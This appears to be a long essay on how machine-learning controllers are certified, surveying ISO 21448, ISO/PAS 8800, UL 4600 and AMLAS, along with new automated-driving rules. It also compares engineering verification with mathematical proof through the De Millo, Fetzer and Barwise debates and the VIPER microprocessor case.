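From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires a third party to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". The wording does not make clear whether a network with frozen weights has such behaviour.

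### Hazards without a fault

The racing car's lidar did not detect a shiny wall, but neither the lidar nor the network malfunctioned. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so it barely applies to such a crash. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards from functions that are inadequate for the situation or from foreseeable misuse.

The developer sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Known hazardous scenarios require a redesign or a narrower operational design domain. The developer has to search for unknown ones, such as the reflective wall before the first crashes, through analysis, simulation and long drives until there is a good argument that the residual risk is acceptable.

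ISO 21448 does not require formal verification, and a proof would not help much with scenarios nobody has identified. Developers can estimate how often new ones will appear with the Good–Turing method, a general statistical technique that the standard does not require. If 10,000 test drives produce 12 kinds of surprise that each occurred exactly once, the chance that the next drive brings a new kind is roughly 12 in 10,000. A developer can then see whether more driving still turns up new problems, but a low estimate does not show how harmful the remaining ones are.

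### Documents written for AI

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both road standards to AI. The developer must derive safety requirements for the AI component, specify and check its data, test the result, and argue that the evidence is sufficient. The developer chooses the methods, which may include formal verification.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, is a technical report and contains no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. In the first, existing safety standards can apply unchanged. In the second they can't, but the developer can identify properties and methods that compensate for the gap. In the third, nobody knows how to do that. The two-unit network from the scalar example would probably fall into the first class, since an engineer can analyse it completely, while a large camera-based driving network would probably fall into the third.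 The successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this advice into requirements.

UL 4600 is an American standard for driverless vehicles and similar products, first published in 2020. It requires a safety case that addresses a long list of topics, and an independent assessment of that case. It does not prescribe a method, test mileage or pass mark, and it accepts both proofs and test campaigns as evidence.

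Its most useful idea for learned controllers may be the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that shows whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds in service. Suppose the case for a cruise control includes the claim that it overspeeds at most once in 10 million kilometres. If the fleet covers that distance and records four overspeeds, the chance of four or more under the claimed rate is at most 1.9%. That is strong evidence against the claim, even if none of the overspeeds caused an accident and an accident count would have missed them.

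### AMLAS, stage by stage

None of these documents explains how to structure an argument about a trained component. The most detailed public guidance is the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It divides the work into six stages, each of which ends with an argument pattern for the developer to fill in. It is mainly for supervised learning that ends before deployment, and its running example is a car that has to detect pedestrians at a crossing.

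1. **Scoping.** The developer works out what the component has to do for the system to be safe, for example locate everyone on or near the crossing when the car is 50 metres away. AMLAS assumes that the system's own safety requirements are right and leaves it to the wider safety case to show this.
2. **Requirements.** The developer turns that duty into something measurable, such as a detection accuracy of at least 0.93 and a position within five pixels of the true one. Experts review the translation, or a simulation shows whether a system that met these numbers would be safe.
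3. **Data.** The data have to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Evidence comes from expert checks and statistics. The team sets aside a verification set that the developers never see.
4. **Learning.** The developers train candidate models, record why they made each choice, and test the candidates on data kept out of training.
5. **Verification.** An independent team shows that the chosen model meets each requirement, by tests, formal verification or both.
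6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model, test the whole system in realistic scenarios, and monitor in service whether the assumptions still hold.

So the claims about requirements and data rest on judgement and statistics, and those about the installed system rest on tests and monitoring. Only the fifth stage offers a choice between testing and proof. Testing requires showing that the test platform represents the real one, and proof requires showing that the formal model represents the network and that the assumptions about the environment are true. The guidance names these claims but doesn't develop them, although they are where the hallway experiment went wrong.

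Hawkins and colleagues point out that proving a network's answer for one image stays the same when pixel values change by up to 0.06 gives the user little information about how the network handles rain. They therefore require a written justification that the formal property captures the safety requirement. Their examples of formal verification include the ACAS Xu proofs, but Bak and Tran found near-collisions, which showed that those proofs did not establish collision avoidance.

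The guidance is weaker where it combines evidence. In one example, a detector that is right 80% of the time decides by majority over several consecutive camera frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so a pedestrian in dark clothing who is hard to see in one frame is probably hard to see in all five.

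*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator, in a deliberately small operational design domain. Even for this limited system, the process calls for 34 separate pieces of evidence.

### A wheeled vehicle trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of examples to inspect, so Imrie and colleagues, also at York, adapted the method as AMLAS-RL. The main change is in the third stage, where a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan replace the three data sets. The four data requirements now apply to whatever generates the experience, usually a simulator, which has to behave like the real world and cover the conditions of use.

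The demonstration uses a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that carries goods to a target. The vehicle receives 48 range-sensor readings, and its environment contains one obstacle and eight unsafe zones that might damage the cargo. The reward function gives a positive reward for getting closer to the target and subtracts 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. After the internal tests went well, a separate team ran 500 random trials, then 250 that began close to the obstacle.

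| Requirement | Random trials | Trials near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the target with energy left in at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average | 17.5 on average |
| Collide in at most 10% of missions | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle complies in general but fails the first two requirements near the obstacle, and they send it back to the third stage. That decision is sensible, but the figures don't fully support either conclusion. With 500 trials, a success rate of 60.8% has a 95% interval of about 56% to 65%, so the tests do not establish that the true rate meets the required 60%. The 57.6% measured near the obstacle is also too close to 60% to show a failure. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on a mission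 to 20 steps, and an average of 15.5 could still include many missions above that limit. Only the collision requirement has solid support, from the random trials, where the upper end of the interval is about 8%.

The last column comes from a kind of formal verification. The team built a Markov model, which assigns a probability to each move from one state to the next, and used the model checker PRISM to calculate the results. The calculation is exact for that model, but the probabilities came from 5,000 more trials in the same simulator, so this column also rests on empirical evidence. The model's states record the vehicle's energy, its situation and its distance from the obstacle and the unsafe zones, but not its heading, so driving towards the obstacle and driving away from it can count as the same state.

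The printed specification also contains an error. The definitions assign 2 to a collision and 3 to reaching the target, but the formulas for the model checker reverse them. Read literally, the formulas require a collision in at least 60% of missions, and a model checker would not have detected the mistake. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the error is probably only in the paper.

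### New rules for automated driving

Governments are also settling on the safety case. In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The regulations come in two texts because countries have signed two different agreements. One is for countries that approve each vehicle type before sale, and the other also suits countries like the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

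According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft from earlier in the year, the manufacturer's main duties are to run an audited safety management system, submit a safety case, and monitor and report on vehicles in service. Validation combines simulation, track tests and road tests, and the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible. Formal proof is not one of these methods, though nothing seems to prevent a manufacturer from citing a proof in the safety case.

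The draft sets no numerical limits, but it does state that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". One could try to prove that a system meets this requirement for all time, but someone would first have to define what it means to cause a collision.

As of early December 2026, the text for countries with prior approval is not yet in force. United Nations (2026), the official notice dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. Guidance on how to apply both texts is unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists a draft for a September session, and a European Commission paper from October, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, still includes the generation of evidence among the points that need more work.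 Authorities may have to judge their first safety cases before they have agreed on what counts as good evidence.

The UN vote does not by itself change American law. The SELF DRIVE Act, a federal bill, would require safety cases, and a House subcommittee forwarded it 12 to 11 in February, according to The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that companies would not routinely have to submit these cases to the regulator, Smart Cities Dive reports. Without outside review, the safety cases would lack the main defence against confirmation bias.

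California has gone further and, since April 2026, has required a safety case for a permit. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that the safety case must cover at least 14 areas and that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) will evaluate its substance. Companies complained that this exceeds UL 4600's definition of a safety case, but the DMV rejected the objection. Before deployment, the DMV must find that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define.

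The same rules set minimum test distances. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one for ordinary cars, and ten times those distances for heavy trucks. The total for cars is a sixteenth of the 1.6 million miles that Kalra and Paddock give for reported crashes. Testing over that distance can expose frequent faults, but the safety case has to support any claim about rare ones.

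The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, but lets manufacturers argue for another. Supporting that rate with driving data alone would take 30 million hours without a death, nearly three times the hours Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026.

### Why developers choose proof or leave it

| Document | Formal methods | Empirical evidence |
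|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Recommended from SIL 2, highly recommended at SIL 4 | Tests at every level |
| ISO 26262 | Recommended at levels C and D | Tests from requirements at every level; service record as an alternative for existing components |
| ISO 21448 | Optional | Scenario tests, simulation and driving to support a residual-risk claim |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Optional | Evidence on data, tests of the AI component and monitoring |
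| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Advice only | Advice only |
| UL 4600 | Optional | Whatever the claims need, with indicators in service |
| AMLAS and AMLAS-RL | Optional if tests cover the requirement | Data checks, independent tests, integration tests and monitoring |
| UN rules of 2026 | Not among the pillars of validation | Simulation, track and road tests, monitoring |
| California's rules of 2026 | No method prescribed | Minimum mileage, safety case and incident reports |

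Cost probably plays a large part in whether developers use formal proof. Under DO-333, a proof can replace some tests, so it may pay for itself. ISO 26262 highly recommends requirements-based tests at every level even when the developer has a proof, so the proof is an extra expense. In a safety case, the reviewers decide how much weight a proof carries.

People who have used formal methods mostly speak well of them. Jim Woodcock and colleagues collected data on 62 industrial projects for *Formal Methods: Practice and Experience* (2009). Of these, 92% reported better quality, and about three times as many reported saving time as losing it. But all of these projects had chosen formal methods, and projects that tried them and gave up were less likely to be in the sample.

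Mario Gleirscher and Diego Marmsoler surveyed 216 professionals in Europe and North America for *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2020). Respondents found formal methods useful and intended to use them more, but found them hard to use and named scalability, skills and education as the main obstacles. AI systems that write proofs have since made lack of skills less of an obstacle.

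Neither survey was about learned components, which give developers a further reason not to rely on proof. Zheng and colleagues write that large networks with open-ended tasks can't be formally verified, because they are too big and nobody can specify what they should do. They also find testing inadequate, since high accuracy or varied inputs do little to show that the whole system is safe. They recommend building explicit interfaces around the network, for example one where the camera software reports each object with its position and an uncertainty, and reserving proof for the parts whose correct behavior can be specified.

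## Where engineering verification departs from mathematical norms

Cost and scale are practical reasons for leaving proof out of certification. In 1979 three American computer scientists gave a more basic reason, arguing that a proof about a program would deserve little confidence even if someone managed to write it.

### Proofs that nobody reads

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) begins by describing how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. An author explains a new proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and submits it to a journal. Readers who find it convincing restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work, which gives them chances to notice mistakes. On this account, confidence comes more from this social process than from the written proof. In one example, an American and a Japanese group of topologists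 announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find an error in the other's. Opinion turned against the Japanese result only when a third group produced another proof that supported the American one.

Nobody reads or reuses a proof about a program the way mathematicians read and reuse each other's proofs. It consists of pages of routine substitutions, and it concerns only one program. De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to think that it would carry over even to a program that differed by a single line. They considered fully automatic verifiers "out of the question". If one did exist, a programmer might feed in 300 lines of code and get back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". She would have to accept this on blind faith, and she still wouldn't know what the program does outside its limits. They also pointed out that people's wishes are informal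 and a program is formal, so getting from one to the other requires an informal step.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied at the time. In a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor* of the Communications of the ACM, he credits the paper with excellent observations but says that it set up a false choice. On one side was sensible engineering that ignored verification, and on the other a wildly unrealistic kind of verification that only its most naive supporters wanted. (He concedes that there were quite a few of them.)

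### Fetzer and the physical machine

The philosopher James Fetzer thought that De Millo and colleagues had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. He argued in Fetzer (1988), *Program verification*, that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is part of a causal process. Nobody can know by deduction alone what a physical object will do, so a proof cannot guarantee a program's performance, even in theory.

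Many verification researchers were furious. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter in Communications of the ACM, denied that anyone in the field was promising an absolute guarantee. Bevier, Smith and Young answered that once an analysis goes down to individual logic gates, the difference between a physical gate and its mathematical description is too small to matter. They wanted accurate predictions about computers rather than mathematical certainty.

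The logician Jon Barwise tried to settle the dispute in his 1989 paper *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He argued that the theorems are about a mathematical model of a computer, and that they apply to the real computer as far as the model fits it. The same is true of all applied mathematics. He used the name "Fallacy of Identification" for confusing a model with the thing it models, and he thought people on both sides had committed it.

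Barwise's own article showed how easily a condition gets lost. It quoted a well-known claim by C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, that deduction from a program's text can reveal all the consequences of running it. Richard Dudley of MIT wrote in to say that the quotation left out the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

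Barwise's argument seems stronger. Fetzer's premise is true, but if it made verification pointless, it would also be pointless to calculate whether a bridge will stand. Barwise thought that engineers have unusually good models of computers but much worse ones of users and surroundings, where he expected the dangerous surprises. The racing car's crash in the hallway fits this view, because the lidar model left out reflections. The safety engineer Peter Ladkin gives a shorter rebuttal in *Fetzer* (2019). He observes that if a specification is logically equivalent to "true", one can prove in a single step that any program meets it. This refutes the literal claim that verification is impossible, but such a specification rules nothing out, so the proof can't be used to predict what a machine will do.

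### What machine checking has changed

The premise about automatic verifiers turned out to be false. Verifiers now settle most of the ACAS Xu problems in seconds, and proof checkers process millions of lines in minutes. The premise about changed programs has become much weaker. A retrained network still needs a new proof, but if the network is small, this may only require rerunning the verifier.

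People can also have good reason to believe a proof that nobody has read, as they did with the Riemann proof. Mathematicians had read its statement, and programmers had written, attacked and repaired the checkers' kernels. De Millo and colleagues described this kind of social process, but here people apply it to a checker, which they can then use on every proof. Confidence does depend on a community, as they argued, but they were wrong that program verification could never have one.

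Machine checking has not helped with the informal step of turning what people want into a specification. In OpenAI's October papers, dozens of Lean files proved something other than their paper's main theorem. Fetzer's 1988 premise about physical objects also still holds.

### VIPER

VIPER was a microprocessor for uses such as aircraft and nuclear reactors, where a fault could kill people. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), part of the British Ministry of Defence, designed it in the 1980s. RSRE kept the design simple enough to analyse and made the chip halt when it detected an error. Promotional material said VIPER had a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it".

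Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge did most of the formal proofs. Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, sets out what they covered, and NASA commissioned a review, Brock and Hunt (1991), *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*. The designers had described VIPER at four levels of detail, from the effect of each instruction down to the logic gates. The evidence connecting them was uneven:

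| Connection | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Instructions to major steps | Machine-checked proof with over a million inferences |
| Instructions to block diagram | Machine-checked account of what the diagram does, but no finished proof that it matches the instructions |
| Block diagram to gates | Simulation with more than 6,000 test patterns, and no proof that they cover every case |
| Gates to chip | Tests of manufactured chips |

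Even the finished proof did not show that VIPER could add, because both of its descriptions represented the arithmetic unit by the same expression, which the proof never had to evaluate. The unfinished proof did deal with the arithmetic. One description took the lowest 32 bits of a 34-bit sum, and the other took them from a 33-bit sum. These are fairly obviously the same, but other cases were less clear, and Cohn's project ended before she could prove that they matched. The specification also left out what happens when an operator resets the chip or the memory fails to respond, so no proof based on it could have covered those events.

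Cohn found errors in two of the designers' descriptions that did not appear in the chips. She also made an error herself, swapping the names of two lines while translating the block diagram into logic. She then deduced plausible results from the wrong diagram and noticed the mistake only later, through an unsystematic inspection.

Brock and Hunt conclude that VIPER "has not been formally verified", though they accept that it was verified in the traditional engineering sense, through extensive simulation and informal checks. In the foreword, John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, was still confident in the design but conceded Fetzer's point that nobody can strictly claim a proof of a physical device.

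Charter Technologies, a British company that had marketed VIPER and tools for it, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991 over the claims made for the chip. In Parliament that June, Tam Dalyell asked about the ministry's announcements on VIPER's reliability and its dealings with Charter, but the minister had nothing to add to an earlier answer (Hansard, 1991). Charter went into liquidation before the case came to trial, as the sociologist Donald MacKenzie recounts in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), so no judge ruled on what "proof" means. In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) had found "fundamental disagreement" about its meaning.

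A buyer could accept either the mathematical or the engineering meaning of "verified" if the seller made clear which one applied. The problem with the VIPER advertisements is that they used the mathematician's word for a mixture of proof, simulation and informal argument. Cohn advised against ever calling a system "verified" without naming the levels of description involved and the assumptions made.

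In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a joint project to verify in Lean "all of the core RV-64 chips" of SP1 Hypercube, a virtual processor. But after a bug came to light, *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) explained that the work had established strong properties for certain parts of the processor.

### Certificates lapse when the system changes

Mathematicians want to settle a claim permanently, as Euclid did when he proved that there are infinitely many primes. A certificate covers one design under stated conditions, and if either changes, the design may need to be verified again. For example, RSRE added circuits to a new version of its VIPER chip, VIPER 1A, so that two chips could check each other. The team had to repeat the gate-level analysis in 1989, but the new circuits had too many inputs for their tool.

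A proof about a network is still correct after the network is retrained, but it no longer describes the controller in the machine, so the certificate ought to lapse. Britain's Ministry of Defence started the VIPER microprocessor project partly because of a similar problem with hardware. Processors with the same part number sometimes behaved differently, so a buyer could not assume that evidence about one chip applied to another.

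If every correction reopens the approval, a developer has a reason to leave a small known fault unfixed. That incentive would be weaker if reapproval meant having a computer redo proofs overnight rather than repeating a year of road tests.

### Acceptable error rates

Engineers may accept a system that has some probability of failure, whereas no journal accepts a theorem that has even a one-in-a-million chance of being false. How low the failure rate must be depends on how much harm a failure would cause. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) gives the usual justification, which is that the things that could go wrong are potentially endless and resources are finite, so it is reasonable to allocate resources in proportion to the risk.

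De Millo and colleagues give a good example in which the risk was small. The Reverse Cuthill–McKee algorithm rearranges large systems of equations so that computers can solve them with less work. For years programmers used it because they knew from experience that it was far better than the original version, although nobody had proved this. If they had been wrong, some calculations would have run more slowly, so it would have been silly to wait for a proof.

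Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, shows what can happen when engineers adopt the mathematical norm. Its designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors, because errors "should not occur in verified programs". A single false assumption could then bring down the whole system. VIPER's designers were wiser on this point. They worked on proofs but also built a chip that stops when something goes wrong.

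Mathematicians have reason to be stricter because other people may use a theorem as a premise in any field and for centuries, so nobody can say how much damage a false one might do. Engineers risk treating an acceptable failure rate as an excuse to ignore known faults. If a team knows that its controller fails in a certain crosswind and could easily fix it, the rarity of that wind is a poor reason to leave the fault in place.

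### Confidential evidence and testimony

Mathematicians will believe an expert who tells them in conversation that a result is true, but Easwaran notes that they do not accept such testimony in a published argument. The norm he calls transferability is meant to make it unnecessary. A certifier has to rely on some testimony, because the applicant may regard the training data and the network's weights as trade secrets, and the authority will not repeat thousands of hours of test flights.

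Relying on testimony can be dangerous. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about a flight-control function on the 737 MAX. That function contributed to the two crashes that killed 346 people.

VIPER is a more encouraging case. Outsiders could compare the advertisements with the proofs largely because RSRE put the design in the public domain. Even so, Brock and Hunt relied partly on what the designers told them, including that nobody had proved the test patterns complete, and the gate-level designs were in the manufacturers' proprietary languages.

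Some reliance on testimony is unavoidable when the evidence is a past test flight. It is harder to defend for a proof about a network, because the authority can run a program to check the proof itself. A company may have good commercial reasons to keep its weights from competitors, but none of them justifies keeping the weights from the certifier. If an authority accepts a report that a verifier returned "proved" without checking the proof, that looks to me like a lapse.

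### Credit for a good process

DO-178C gives credit for careful work, which a referee would not accept as grounds for passing a proof. Rushby closely examines the standard's section on reviewing a program's high-level requirements, which have to match the requirements for the whole system. Two of the section's seven objectives address this match directly, requiring that nothing be missing or wrong and that nothing be included that the system does not need. The other five are less direct. One is that the requirements be verifiable. "Brake within 0.3 seconds" meets this objective and "brake promptly" does not, although 0.3 seconds could still be the wrong figure. Rushby reads such objectives as reasons to trust that the reviewers could properly compare the program's requirements with the system's.

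Mathematicians also take the process into account, but unofficially. They are quicker to read and believe a proof by someone with a record of careful work. They can leave that record out of the published argument because readers can inspect the proof itself. Engineers cannot confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours by inspection, so they rely partly on evidence about the process.

Whether an orderly development process deserves credit as evidence of safety is an empirical question. The safety record of hand-written aviation software suggests that it does for that kind of software, even if nobody can say how much each process objective contributes. For learned controllers, giving full credit for orderly data collection and training would be premature until there is evidence that these make controllers safer.

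### Deciding before the evidence is complete

Mathematicians can usually leave a question open without harming anyone. Goldbach's conjecture has been unresolved since 1742, and when a group of Japanese topologists could not reconcile their result with a contradictory American one, they took more time to think. If a certifier delays a decision on a new system, the existing one stays in service, and any accidents it causes continue.

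Suppose that a new braking controller would save ten lives a year, but an assessor sees a 5% chance of a fault that would cost 40 lives a year. Approving it now saves an average of

$$10 - 0.05 \times 40 = 8$$

lives a year. If another year of work would cut the chance of the fault to 1%, the average would rise to 9.6. The delay costs eight lives and then gains 1.6 a year, so it takes five years to pay off. If the fault could cost 1,000 lives a year, approving the controller now would lose 40 a year on average, and she should clearly wait.

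The need to decide is a good reason to act on incomplete evidence, but not to describe it as complete. VIPER chips were already in production when Cohn's group began its first proof, and they were on sale by the time she turned to the block diagram. A ministry might reasonably have bought them on the strength of the simulations and tests, but the chips were advertised to buyers as having a finished proof.

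For decades, mathematicians have published results that begin "assuming the Riemann hypothesis", so readers know which results would lose their support if the hypothesis were false. A certificate limited to certain routes or weather can also make clear what it depends on, provided that it states the assumption behind each limit.

### Proof checkers and tool qualification

The two fields come closest in how they treat their software tools. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, covers tool qualification, the process of showing that a tool is reliable enough for a particular use. A tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The requirements are strictest for tools that could put an error into the aircraft's software, such as code generators. A tool that could only fail to detect an error falls into one of the two lowest of five qualification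 levels. Neural network verifiers would normally be in this group, which seems lenient given how many false claims they have reported as proved.

Lean users follow much the same rule when they let unreliable programs search for proofs and trust only the kernel to check them. An applicant could likewise use a fast, unqualified verifier and qualify only a small checker for its proofs.

NASA and the company Galois have built something similar for runtime monitors. NASA's Copilot system turns a short description of a monitor into C code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that, each time the Copilot compiler runs, tries to prove that the resulting C program behaves exactly as the description requires, instead of trying to prove the whole compiler correct. The team built the tool in just under a year,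 and it exposed several compiler bugs, including one that made the sign function return 1 for zero instead of 0. An auditor no longer has to trust the compiler, but must trust the tool and its model of how C programs behave.

In 1989 Cohn suggested a further safeguard, which she credits to K. Hanna. If everyone agreed on a format for finished proofs, a program at one site could check a proof produced at another, and people would have to trust fewer systems. The exported Riemann proof served this purpose, and certifiers could ask applicants for an exported proof too.

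Checking the statement of a theorem resembles validation, because in both, people read a fairly short text and ask whether it says what they meant. A reader who knew how VIPER worked could have noticed that its specification did not mention resets, but a proof checker would not have detected the omission. Scott and colleagues make the same distinction. Their tool proves that the code matches the description of a monitor, but not that the monitor watches for the right thing.

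A mathematician has an easier task than a certifier because she compares the Lean text with a definition that thousands of experts already share. A certifier has to compare a specification with what passengers, pilots and bystanders need, and the specification's assumptions with how an aircraft behaves in the air. The certifier can do some of this by reading, but the rest requires flight tests.
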